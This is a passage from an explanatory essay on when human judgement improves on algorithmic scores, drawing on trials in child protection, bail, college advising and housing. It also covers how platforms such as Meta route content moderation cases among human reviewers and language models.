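The teams chose better among children with similar scores. They did not investigate more families or shift their investigations toward children with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm than the equivalent children in the other group. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the score.

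A score that people don't follow can still help if it saves them work. This one summarised in a number information that was nearly all in files the workers could already search. When teams had the score, their meeting notes more often mentioned siblings and custody, and more often used words about timing, such as "new" and "prior". These changes were only a few percentage points, but they fit the idea that workers spent less effort finding the history and more comparing it with the new allegation.

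Almost all the benefit came from complicated cases. Harm fell among children whose cases took at least 15 minutes to discuss or had notes containing words like "unclear", and hardly changed among the rest.

### Would the score alone have done better?

The trial had no group in which the agency chose whom to investigate by score alone, because state law requires some investigations regardless of the family's history. For example, a child with a clear allegation of sexual abuse but no past contact with the agency might score very low. Grimon and Mills therefore had to estimate what would have happened if the agency had investigated only the 30% of children with the highest scores.

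They started with the families whose teams had no score. When the team's decision matched the one the score would have led to, they used the child's actual outcome. When the team investigated but using the score would not have led to a visit, they assumed that the child would have been just as well off without one, which favours the score. When using the score would have led to a visit but the team did not investigate, they tried a wide range of assumptions about how much a visit helps.

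Even with this advantage, the score alone did slightly worse than the teams that had the score, unless a visit helped far more than seems realistic. The difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that the score improved the teams' decisions, but weaker evidence that teams with the score did better than the score alone.

A second estimate concerned whether the agency should have required teams to investigate every child with the top score of 20. Among children with that score whom teams chose not to visit, later harm was about 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams did not have the score, but only 0.1 above when they did. Compulsory visits might have prevented a lot of harm before the tool was introduced, but teams using the tool had already found most of the children who needed a visit.

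The score also measured something slightly different from what the teams had to decide. Suppose one family scores 19 because of a long history, but an investigator visited last month and nothing has changed. Another scores 7, but a neighbour reports that a violent ex-partner has just moved back in. The first child may face the higher risk over two years, but the second probably has more to gain from a visit this week. Unlike a rule based on the score, a team can take that into account.

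### Uncertain results on race

The results on race are much less certain than those on harm. The sample included only 170 Black children, under 4% of the total. Without the score, teams investigated Black children with below-median risk about 60 percentage points more often than other children at the same risk level. With the score, the gap almost disappeared. But some groups in that comparison had as few as 23 children, so a few decisions could have changed the result considerably.

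Differences in harm between disadvantaged children and others appeared to shrink by 50–80%, whether measured by race, ethnicity, sex or income. None of these reductions was statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers withdrew after tracing it to a software error.

According to the estimates, relying on the score alone would have led the agency to investigate more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm. If so, the teams were protecting some families from unnecessary investigations.

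The trial has other limits. It took place in one wealthy, mostly white county, and removals to foster care and reports of maltreatment did not change significantly. Rhema Vaithianathan, who developed the tool, co-led the research programme that included the trial, although the researchers registered the trial in advance.

### Earlier evidence from Pittsburgh

The Colorado tool had a predecessor in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined what staff there did when the software gave them a wrong score. They overrode many of these scores, which suggests they were considering more than the score.

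*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarises another of the study's findings, that a larger share of the families the county investigated went on to receive services after it introduced the tool. The summary concludes that staff and software together did better than either alone. A before-and-after comparison can't establish that, because it includes no period in which the software decided by itself, and because the county also decides who receives services.

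Grimon and Mills cite two earlier studies of child protection tools, one by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince and one by Rittenhouse and colleagues. Both found that racial disparities in interventions narrowed when staff had the tool's score, but their evidence on whether children were better off was less clear.

### College advisers who know the student

Some knowledge comes only from talking to the person concerned. At Georgia State University, a student told an adviser that a medical condition made it hard to walk long distances, which the adviser could not have learned from a risk score built from admissions data and grades. The adviser worked out a timetable with classrooms close together, and the student got good grades that term.

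Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for signs of such knowledge in the records of an advising programme that combined software alerts with frequent meetings. An earlier randomised trial had found that the programme raised students' grades and graduation rates at Georgia State, but not at any of the other ten institutions that took part.

The researchers paired students who looked nearly identical in the university's data, then randomly swapped the advice within each pair. If advisers acted only on what was in the data, the swaps should not change how well the advice predicted grades or re-enrolment. The swaps did change this for five of the 20 types of advice. Those five types accounted for 5,615 of the 8,385 pieces of advice, so the researchers describe two-thirds of the advice as potentially "expertly targeted".

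"Potentially" matters here because the two-thirds figure counts every use of those five types of advice, whether or not anyone had found the advice to be good. A student who asks for help with next term's timetable probably already intends to come back, so the advice would predict re-enrolment even if it had no effect. Three of the five types were associated with worse results, which could mean that advisers spotted students in trouble or that the advice did harm. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data of this kind can't settle which explanation is right. They also examined the advisers' notes, which showed that advisers used facts about money, health and career plans. The study is good evidence that advisers knew things the software didn't, but not that they used that knowledge well.

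### Who takes the blame

Whether an official overrides an algorithm also depends on what happens to the official if the override goes wrong. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a change in Kentucky that separates this influence from accuracy. Bail judges there could already hear whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money for release if the risk was low or moderate. The method for calculating risk stayed the same.

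Albright found that, in cases near the threshold, the recommendation by itself increased release without money bail by 30–40%. It told judges nothing new, so it should have had no effect if they cared only about information. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, which got no recommendation, and allowed for judges who had previously ignored the risk levels.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less risky for judges. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed a lenient recommendation can blame the legislature, while one who rejected a strict recommendation would not have that defense. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't show what the judges were thinking.

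Kentucky's judges could override the recommendation with a reason as short as "flight risk", so even advice that is easy to reject can change many decisions. This gives a lot of power to whoever sets the threshold for the advice. In Kentucky, 90% of defendants fell below the threshold, whereas judges had previously released only 32% without money bail. The legislature was using the recommendation to ask for more leniency, but it could have used the same risk scores to ask for much stricter decisions.

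Albright also suggests that the bail judges who became harsher after a violent case may have feared public criticism rather than misjudged the next defendant's risk. Training might correct a mistaken belief about risk, but it would do little for a judge worried about losing an election.

### The case against relying on human oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that laws should stop treating a human reviewer as a safeguard. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Few cite evidence that people can do what the policies require.

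Much of the evidence suggests that professionals who override an algorithm don't decide better than it does. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and examine the case less carefully. It leads them to miss problems the system doesn't flag and to follow bad advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Explanations of an algorithm's output can increase people's trust in its wrong answers.

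Green also sees a contradiction in asking government staff to catch an algorithm's mistakes when the government usually adopted the algorithm because it predicts better than they do.

Green's second claim is that the promise of human oversight makes bad tools acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and that if it may, the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness remain.

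Green shares Wagner's worry that the reviewer will be blamed for other people's choices. When Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors had chosen to use it.

Instead, Green would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that any human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

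### How the argument fares against the trial

The bail study, which came out after Green's article, strongly supports his first claim. The Colorado trial fits it less well, since professionals with full discretion and a fallible score got better results. But those workers were deciding about a family, with the score as one piece of evidence, and nobody asked them to check whether it was right. Green's argument is much stronger against asking someone to check a prediction than against giving a prediction to someone who already has a decision to make.

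The trial counts against one piece of Green's advice. He writes that if an algorithm ignores something essential to the decision, the agency should build it in or stop using the algorithm. The Colorado agency left the current allegation, an essential fact, out of its score, partly so that workers would know what they had to contribute. Grimon and Mills think this may have helped.

Green's point about legitimacy still holds. The trial can't show that oversight works in agencies that have never tested it, and a law requiring a human reviewer does not require them to test it. An agency that ran such a trial before adopting a tool would produce the kind of evidence Green wants.

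### Why the results differ

| | Bail judges | Child protection teams | College advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people knew that the software didn't | Details in a short report | The current allegation and other records | What students told them |
| Who decided | One judge | About five workers, who had to agree | One adviser |
| Time | Usually decided before a hearing of under five minutes | Minutes, with a quarter of discussions lasting 15 or more | About ten meetings per student |
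| Feedback | Little, since another judge usually handled any new arrest | Some, since many families came back | Regular, since advisers saw the same students again |
| What the software provided | Scores and a recommendation | A score | A risk level |
| What researchers measured | Misconduct after release | Hospital visits | Grades and re-enrolment |

These conditions all differ at once, so nobody can say how much each contributes. Information probably matters most. The child protection teams knew the central fact of the case, which the software lacked. The bail judges had only a little extra information, some of it useful and some misleading, and seldom asked the defendant any questions. The better judges show that even a little can help, but most people in that position would decide better if they ignored it.

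The evidence on teamwork is weaker. Colorado had no individual decision-makers to compare the teams with, and larger teams did not clearly prevent more harm than smaller ones, although they reduced some disparities more. Having to agree may stop a team member from acting on a vivid memory of a recent case, but no one has tested this here.

Feedback could help bail judges in particular. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling them about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. But the judges would never hear about the people they had jailed needlessly, so they might well become too strict.

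Whether professionals or the algorithm decide better also depends on the goal of the decision. The bail algorithm predicts almost exactly what judges are legally required to minimise, so the comparison favours the algorithm. In child protection, the score predicts foster care, while the team has to judge who would benefit from a visit. An algorithm that predicts a single outcome better than people do may still be a poor guide to a decision with several aims.

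### What carries over to content moderation

A moderator who sees only the flagged post and has a few seconds to judge it is much like the weaker bail judges. She has the same task as the classifier and little more information, so her overrides may well make decisions worse. A moderator who can read the caption on the bus video, knows the language and has time to look at the account is closer to a Colorado social worker. Platforms can't give every post 15 minutes, so any benefit depends on choosing the right cases for longer review.

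Albright's result probably applies to content moderation too. If a moderator's screen recommends removal and she leaves the post up, she has to explain that decision when something goes wrong. Showing her the evidence without a recommendation might reduce the pressure to remove the post.

There is little direct evidence on moderators. *MoMoE* (2025), which proposes a system to assist moderators, notes a lack of studies of this kind. It cites research from 2019 and 2020 to support the view that people often judge context better than software does, but that research predates today's language models.

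*AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) reports an experiment modelled on Community Notes, which lets X users add context to misleading posts. People wrote notes, received supportive, neutral or argumentative AI feedback, and could then revise their notes. In a second experiment, 1,354 participants rated the original and revised versions, and the researchers concluded that AI feedback can improve notes. The study didn't test whether moderators who overrule a classifier are usually right.

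A platform could test whether people who override an algorithm improve on its decisions more easily than a court can. Experts can review a post after its removal, whereas nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The platform could randomly assign the same flagged posts to different moderators, showing some of them the classifier's recommendation and others only the post and its context. A panel that knew neither the moderators' decisions nor the classifier's could then judge each post using all the available facts. The results would show which moderators improve on the classifier, on what kinds of posts, and whether seeing its recommendation helps them.

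## Which cases should get scarce human attention?

Human reviewers can check only a tiny share of what people post. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures for the spring of 2023, when it had about 15,000 reviewers and 60 billion posts a month, or about four million posts per reviewer. Even if reviewers always made better decisions than the software, the platform would have to choose their cases carefully.

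### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule for deciding whether to review a post uses four numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the post breaks the rules, *F* the cost of removing it wrongly, *N* the cost of missing a violation, and *r* the cost of a review. For now, assume the reviewer is always right.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the post up | *pN* |
| Remove it automatically | (1 − *p*)*F* |
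| Send it to a reviewer | *r* |

Reviewing a post costs less than leaving it up when *p* is above *r*/*N*, and less than removing it when *p* is below 1 − *r*/*F*. The platform should therefore review the post when *p* lies between those two values.

If both kinds of mistake cost 10 and a review costs 1, the band where review is worthwhile runs from *p* = 0.1 to 0.9. At *p* = 0.5, either automatic choice has an expected cost of 5, so a review saves 4. At *p* = 0.95, automatic removal has an expected cost of 0.5, which is less than the cost of a review.

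A permanent ban does more damage than the removal of a post, so the same score can justify removing a post automatically but not closing an account. If *F* is 40, the top of the review band rises to 0.975. A case at 0.95 then deserves review, because banning the account without review has an expected loss of 2.

Platforms have long used a rough version of this rule by saving reviewers for less certain cases, as Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explained. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies the same trade-off to moderation by language models, with the aim of minimising the combined cost of mistakes and human review.

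### Fallible reviewers and misleading scores

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they are wrong 10% of the time and each mistake counts as a loss of 10, a review adds a loss of 1 in time and another 1 in expected mistakes. The band of cases worth reviewing then narrows to between 0.2 and 0.8, and it disappears if reviewers are wrong 40% of the time.

For a ban with *F* at 40, a 10% reviewer error rate moves the band to between about 0.38 and 0.95. The bottom rises by much more than the top moves because a fallible reviewer might ban someone the software would have left alone. Sending a probably innocent person's account to a careless reviewer can therefore leave that person worse off.

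The assumption behind these figures is that reviewers are as reliable on the cases the software gets wrong as on the rest. A reviewer who sees the bus video without its caption may repeat the software's mistake, which would waste the review.

The rule also requires calibrated scores, meaning that about 95% of posts scored 0.95 break the platform's rules. If only 80% do, automatic removal has an expected loss of 2 per post instead of 0.5. The platform should have reviewed those posts, but the software's overconfident scores kept them from reaching reviewers.

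Scores that are calibrated on average can still be wrong for a particular group. For example, a platform might have 1,000 posts with a score of 0.95, 950 in a major language and 50 in a minor one. If 97% of the first group and 57% of the second break the rules, the overall figure is 95%, which matches the score. But automatic removal has an expected loss of 4.3 for each post in the minor language. The platform would find this only by checking a random sample in each language, and could then adjust the scores or thresholds to match.

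*Safety-Flag* (2026) is a benchmark for the calibration and reliability of language models used as moderators. *LLM Performance Predictors* trains a second model to estimate, from the moderating model's output, how uncertain that model's decision is.

### When reviews compete with each other

When every reviewer is busy, sending one more post to review makes the others wait, and a harmful post may spread in the meantime. *r* therefore includes this delay as well as the reviewer's wages. Suppose a surge of posts raises *r* from 1 to 3 in the first example. The band shrinks from 0.1–0.9 to 0.3–0.7, so a post at 0.8 that qualified for review before the surge no longer does.

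Fixed thresholds don't account for how many posts are already waiting for review. Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that sends a post for review only if the expected loss from relying on the software exceeds the estimated loss from delaying other posts. They estimate the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, this rule worked substantially better than rules that ignored congestion.

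Borderline cases are not always the best use of a reviewer's time. A mild insult might have a 50% chance of breaking the rules, with either mistake causing 2 units of harm. The expected harm without a review is then 1 unit. A possible threat might have only a 5% chance of being real, but missing a real one would cause 100 units of harm, while removing a joke would cause 10. Leaving the post up is the better automatic choice, but its expected harm is still 5 units. Reviewing the threat therefore prevents five times as much expected harm as reviewing the insult, even though the software is much less certain about the insult.

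### Saving an override for a better case

Officials face a similar problem when they can make only a few exceptions, because each one uses up a housing place, a hospital bed or some of a manager's tolerance. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models how an official should spread a fixed number of overrides over time.

In their model, two households compete for one place in each period. The default gives it to the household in greater need, but the other household would sometimes benefit more. The gain from an override is the difference in benefit. The official can see the gain in today's case but not in future ones.

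The best policy is to override only when today's gain is at least as large as the value of saving the override. If the official has *k* overrides left, that value is the total benefit she can expect from the remaining periods with *k* overrides, minus the benefit she can expect with *k* − 1. This value falls as time runs out, because there are fewer chances left to use a saved override.

Suppose an official has one override and two weeks to use it. Each week there is a one-half chance that the default is right and an override would gain nothing. Otherwise, the gain follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so small gains are common and large ones rare. An override saved for the second week is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average, so she should use it in the first week only if the gain is at least 0.5.

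Such a gain has about a 30% chance of occurring and averages 1.5 when it does. Otherwise, she keeps an override worth 0.5. Her expected gain is therefore 0.30 × 1.5 + 0.70 × 0.5, or about 0.80.

| Policy | Expected gain | Chance of never using the override |
|---|---|---|
| Always save it for the second week | 0.50 | 50% |
| Use it at the first chance of any gain | 0.75 | 25% |
| Use it in the first week only for a gain of at least 0.5 | 0.80 | 35% |
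| Know both weeks' gains in advance | 0.875 | 25% |

The patient policy performs better than using the override at once, but it leaves the override unused more often. So a manager who finds unused overrides at the end of the year can't conclude that the staff were too rigid.

Pokharel and colleagues' main result is that the override rate depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not their size. If every gain in the example were ten times larger, the value of saving the override would also be ten times larger, so the threshold would rise to 5. The official would still use the override in the first week about 30% of the time.

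The shape of the distribution of benefits matters because it determines how much the official can gain by waiting. In one of the paper's comparisons, two distributions have the same average benefit, but one has far more extreme values. The official uses the override in the first week 32% of the time under the milder distribution and 20% under the more extreme one. An office that rarely overrides its software may therefore be saving exceptions for the few cases where they would prevent a disaster.

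The policy is somewhat unfair because it can treat otherwise identical cases differently depending on when they arrive. A household that would gain 0.4 from an exception is refused in the first week but would get the place in the second if the override were still available. The model also assumes that the official can judge each gain accurately, which many officials can't.

### How caseworkers in St. Louis made exceptions

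Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from 2008 to 2014 in St. Louis, where caseworkers placed homeless households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing. Transitional housing was scarcer and offered more support. Because the caseworkers had no scoring formula to override, the researchers inferred their usual practice by fitting a short decision tree to 34 facts about each household. They counted any placement that differed from the tree's prediction as an override. By that measure, 21.3% of placements were overrides.

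Caseworkers' exceptions varied with the places available. When 4.4 more households than usual had left transitional housing in the past week, the odds that a caseworker would downgrade someone from predicted transitional housing to a shelter were 19% lower. When 5.7 more households than usual had left shelters, the odds of this downgrade were 16% higher, and the odds of an upgrade to transitional housing were 16% lower.

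This fits the model, in which a vacancy makes an exception easier to grant, but the researchers acknowledge that it also fits any other theory in which officials respond to scarcity. When they counted departures in the previous calendar week instead of the past seven days, the effects had the same direction, but only the effect on upgrades after shelter departures remained statistically significant.

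The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and overrides were more common in October, when the federal financial year starts, than in November, December or June. Using overrides early would make sense if waiting seldom produced a much better case. But households that had waited all weekend may have been in a worse state by Monday. The researchers tested whether the number of remaining places mattered more as the year went on, and found no evidence that it did.

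The biggest limitation is that nobody recorded what the routine was. Some apparent overrides may be cases where the decision tree got the routine wrong, and a more flexible statistical model lowers the override rate to 18.8%. The data also don't directly measure how much each household gained. The researchers estimate that households that caseworkers upgraded stood to gain more from the switch than random households with the same prediction, but were less vulnerable. If so, caseworkers used their discretion to favour benefit over need, which not every housing service would want.

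### Four ways to choose cases

An organisation can have people review the cases that software classifies with low confidence, those with the most serious consequences, appealed cases, or a random sample. Each method reveals different mistakes.

| Method | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Cases the software can't separate | Confident mistakes |
| Severity | The most harmful mistakes | Small mistakes, even if there are thousands |
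| Appeal | Mistakes that depend on facts only the affected person knows | Mistakes against people who don't appeal |
| Random audit | The overall error rate and unexpected patterns | Most individual mistakes |

Imagine that a platform's software removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 with low confidence and 90,000 with high confidence. If 30% of the low-confidence removals and 2% of the high-confidence removals are wrong, the software has made 4,800 mistakes. The platform has capacity for 1,000 accurate reviews.

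Reviewers find 300 mistakes if they check only uncertain cases, and 500 if they check 1,000 appeals and half are justified. They find only 48 in a random sample, which looks like a poor use of their time.

But about 18 of those 48 are confident mistakes, which the first method would never find. Each post in the sample represents about 100 removals. If 12 of the 18 come from one bad entry in a matching bank, that entry has probably caused around 1,200 wrongful removals, and the platform can reverse them all and delete the entry. So although random audits find individual mistakes slowly, they can be a very good way to identify what causes them.

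Reviewers' decisions also help software learn. But if reviewers see only the cases an algorithm selects, Lykouris and Weng note, it learns little about the rest. Their system reserves some reviews for posts that would improve later decisions, even if they aren't urgent. It keeps at most one such post waiting at a time, so these reviews don't crowd out other work.

Severity needs careful definition. Meta prioritises content that could cause harm offline or is spreading quickly. Both factors measure the danger of leaving a post up. A post that the software has already removed can't spread, so it would rank low on the second factor, however much its author needed it. To protect people from wrongful removals, the ranking would also have to count what the user has lost, such as an account that provides their income.

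An appeal can also change the probability that the original decision was right. Suppose the software sends posts scoring between 0.1 and 0.9 to human review and automatically removes a group of posts that score 0.97. Out of every 100 of these posts, 97 broke the rules and three did not. Suppose also that people whose posts broke no rules are ten times as likely to appeal as the others. Weighting the three by ten gives odds of 97 to 30, so an appealed post has only a 76% chance of having broken the rules, which is well inside the review band. If both groups appeal equally often, the appeal itself doesn't change this probability, but what the user writes in it still might.

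### Must a person review every appeal?

Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that human review of every contested decision is neither practical nor desirable. They read Article 20 of the DSA as requiring human supervision of the complaint system, but not necessarily human review of each complaint, partly because the accompanying recital applies human review to "systems".

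Their practical argument starts from the volume of decisions. In three months, YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments. But the workload depends on how many people appeal and how long each review takes. If users appealed 1% of the removed comments and each review took 30 seconds, about 200 full-time reviewers could handle the appeals. At five minutes each, YouTube would need about 2,000 reviewers, and if the appeal rate also rose to 10%, it would need about 20,000. Reviewing every appeal is therefore possible at low appeal rates, especially if the reviews are quick.

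The case against quick reviews is stronger. Moderators already work to demanding quotas, and Griffin and Stallman expect more cases to lead to more rubber-stamping. They also reject the idea that a hurried review by a poorly paid worker on the other side of the world protects the user's dignity.

One proposal is to have a smaller, better-paid group of experts review representative samples and use what they find to correct the software. These experts would need to understand what triggered each decision. People who lose an entire account would normally be able to talk to a human representative, with possible exceptions for spam and duplicate accounts. Staff could also move resources to urgent subjects, such as political misinformation before a close election.

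This plan would probably prevent more mistakes than briefly reviewing every complaint, but no human would review some people's complaints. If an expert finds the flaw that led to the removal of the Athens woman's video, the next person to condemn racist abuse may benefit, but the discovery won't help her unless the platform also searches for past removals with the same cause. If her case is unusual enough, no sample may ever include one like it.

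CYRILLA, a legal database, describes a case in which Meta removed a news outlet's post and then queued it for an additional check. Nobody reviewed it, partly "due to the capacity allocated to the market". Meta might have reviewed the post if it had assigned more staff to that market. The post's author had no control over staffing and could not have made a review more likely by writing more carefully.

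A hurried hearing may be worth little, but that doesn't justify having none, because some appeals take very little time to review. A person can read a 50-word explanation in about 12 seconds. If it points to a caption the software ignored, the user has already done the hardest part of the work by finding the missing fact, and the reviewer knows where to look. A platform could have a person briefly read every appeal that offers a new fact, and allow more time if the fact might change the result. Users would soon learn to write something in the box, but reading a few irrelevant sentences takes much less time than investigating every removal from the beginning.

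### When two good models disagree

All of these methods except random audit and appeal depend on a score, and a score can be arbitrary. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested how this arbitrariness affected admissions at a selective US university that received 19,545 applications in the cycle they studied.

Researchers built two models of similar accuracy to predict who would be admitted. One was trained on one year of past applications and the other on two. Each gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers randomly chose which score the admissions officers saw. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, and for about one in five the gap was three points or more.

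When the models disagreed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.21). The results rule out an effect much above one percentage point, but a one-point effect would still be substantial. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so it would raise their chances by about a quarter.

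The officers never learned that the models disagreed, so the experiment tested whether uncertainty in the scores affected decisions, not whether telling officers about it would help. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers ignored the scores or used them but gave little weight to small differences.

The university's procedure probably limited the harm, because a person reviewed every application and the score served only as a rough guide to which ones to read early or look at again. If the university had rejected low scorers automatically, the choice between two equally good models would have determined whether anyone read many of the applications. The same problem can arise in content moderation, where a post might go to a reviewer if one model scores it at 0.88 but be removed automatically if another scores it at 0.93.

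A large disagreement between models could be a reason for human review, since it would be a useful sign of uncertainty. But two models trained on similar data can make the same mistake with high confidence.

### When to show a recommendation

When a case reaches a person, the organisation must also decide whether to show them the software's recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyses what happens when a recommendation acts as a default and overruling it has a downside for the decision-maker. This is close to Albright's explanation for the behaviour of Kentucky's bail judges.

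In the model, a person who rejects the recommendation and turns out to be wrong faces an extra personal penalty, such as an audit or public criticism. Suppose a moderator treats a wrongful removal and a missed violation as equally bad, at 10 each. Without a recommendation, she removes a post if she thinks it has more than a 50% chance of breaking the rules. If the software recommends removal and she expects an extra penalty of 10 for leaving up a post that proves harmful, her threshold falls to 10 ÷ (10 + 10 + 10), or 33%. If she has read the caption and thinks the chance is 40%, she still removes the post, and the platform loses the benefit of what she learned from the caption.

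McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two changes. The software could less often recommend the option that is risky to overrule. It could also display "don't know", or withhold its score, when its prediction is least certain. Withholding a score loses some information, but it removes the pressure to agree in the cases where the person's own knowledge is most useful.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested related ideas in an online experiment, described in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. Each of 1,083 participants made 25 decisions about whether to hire invented applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type. Either fact alone was enough to get 76% of the decisions right.

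| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's best guess in every case | 76.2% |
| A recommendation in some cases and silence in others | 78.8% |
| Advice designed for the jobs where people needed help | 81.6% |
| Advice designed for those jobs, with silence in some cases | 80.1% |

Participants did better when the algorithm could stay silent than when it always gave its best guess, and slightly better still when its advice was designed around what they already knew. All the engineering applicants were good, and participants could see this, so the most successful algorithm ignored engineers and gave the best advice for the other two jobs. On its own, it would have made more mistakes than the ordinary algorithm because it recommended rejecting some good engineers, but participants could easily correct that advice and often did.

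A platform could apply this by designing advice for the posts that moderators find difficult, even if the advice is worse on posts they find easy. But the experiment gave participants complete information about how jobs and personality types related to ability, and no moderator has information that complete. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received advice answered at least one question about their algorithm incorrectly, and the benefits of the better designs were mostly unclear in that group. Moderators would need to know what information the software lacks and what it means when the software gives no advice.

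## Can a language model supply the judgement itself?

Platforms must choose carefully which cases people review because reviewers are scarce and can consider things a classifier can't. Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions, may weaken both reasons. A language model can read the Athens woman's caption, compare it with the platform's rule on racist abuse and find that the exception for condemning abuse applies. If models did this reliably, every disputed post could get the kind of reading that only a few get now.

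### How a language model moderates

The platform sends the model a prompt containing its written policy, the post and any context it wants considered. The model returns a decision, usually with a short rationale. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) divides a policy into the labels a post can receive, the principles behind them, and the detailed rules and exceptions.

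Bluesky's policy is about 3,000 words long and Meta's is about 26,000. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about 13 minutes for the first and almost two hours for the second. Moderators have to work largely from memory, but software can process the whole text again for every post.

An older classifier learns its categories from labelled examples, so adding an exception usually requires new examples and more training. With a language model, the platform can write the exception into the prompt. Majumdar and colleagues' results suggest that training a model on one fixed set of categories partly removes this advantage. They tested Llama Guard, a safety model trained that way, on 1,000 harmless posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. It wrongly flagged 15% of the posts under its own categories and 4% when given Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model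 it was built from flagged 2%.

A language model can also use facts that older systems ignore. In the earlier example of 100 posts with identical recorded features, a model that reads the captions could separate the 30 people condemning abuse from the 70 committing it. But the platform still has to supply those facts. Majumdar and colleagues gave their models each post without the surrounding conversation, which they acknowledge matters for judging whether a reply is rude.

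### The limits that remain

If the platform allows only "remove" or "leave up", a model that would otherwise recommend a warning screen still has to pick one of the two.

Routing also remains a problem, partly because of cost. Majumdar and colleagues paid about $49 to run Google's Gemini 3.5 on 4,000 posts with Bluesky's full policy, or 1.2 cents a post. At that price, reading the 60 billion posts a month that Facebook reported in 2023 would cost about $735 million a month. Meta can run its own models for much less, but it still has good reason to let cheaper software choose which posts the language model reads. If matching software removes the bus video first, the model never reads the caption, even though it could have understood it.

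Using a better model also doesn't make it clear who is responsible for a mistake. The company can blame the model, the model's developer can blame the company's prompt, and the user may be unable to tell who is right.

### Meta replaces its reviewers

Meta is running the largest test of this approach. In March 2026 it announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models.

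Meta (2026) described the early tests as promising. One system found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the company's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta said the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. It promised to deploy them only once they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and said people would keep a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against account bans.

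Most of these examples involve finding a pattern that a person would miss. In one, the AI stopped an account takeover by linking a login from a new place, a changed password and profile edits, each of which looked harmless alone. Finding such patterns is a different skill from recognising that someone has repeated an insult to condemn it.

heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that language models had already taken over half of all human review requests at Meta. For some types of content, Meta plans to have AI handle nine in ten by the end of 2026. The newspaper's sources said the change would save billions of dollars and was mainly meant to help pay for Meta's investment in AI. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta disputes this and says the reason is quality.

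*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) recounts what Meta employees told the *Guardian* about the results in November 2026. They said some teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff. According to them, the AI often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts it should have left alone. Users also found it harder to get mistakes fixed, even if they knew someone at the company.

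Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans, on average, when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more actual violations.

The employees and the company could both be right, because employees hear about the cases that go wrong, while an average mostly reflects routine ones. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome, since the employees have watched colleagues lose their jobs and Meta has already committed to the change.

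### What an average of 13% can hide

If human reviewers are wrong in 10% of removals in every language, a model that makes 13% fewer mistakes has an error rate of 8.7%. If 90% of removals are in major languages, where the model's error rate is 8%, and 10% are in smaller languages, where it is 15%, the average is still 8.7%. Meta could then truthfully report an improvement even though people who post in the smaller languages face 50% more mistakes than before. Readers could see this only if Meta published results for each language.

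Meta would also need to report results by severity. A system could avoid hundreds of mistakes about mild insults while making a few more about death threats or permanent bans, and the average would still improve.

Unusual cases need a separate test. If one post in 1,000 resembles the bus video, a random sample of 10,000 posts contains about ten, and the model could get all ten wrong with almost no effect on its score. Meta could instead assemble several thousand difficult posts, including satire, quoted abuse and footage of atrocities, and have experts who know the language and the context decide the right answers.

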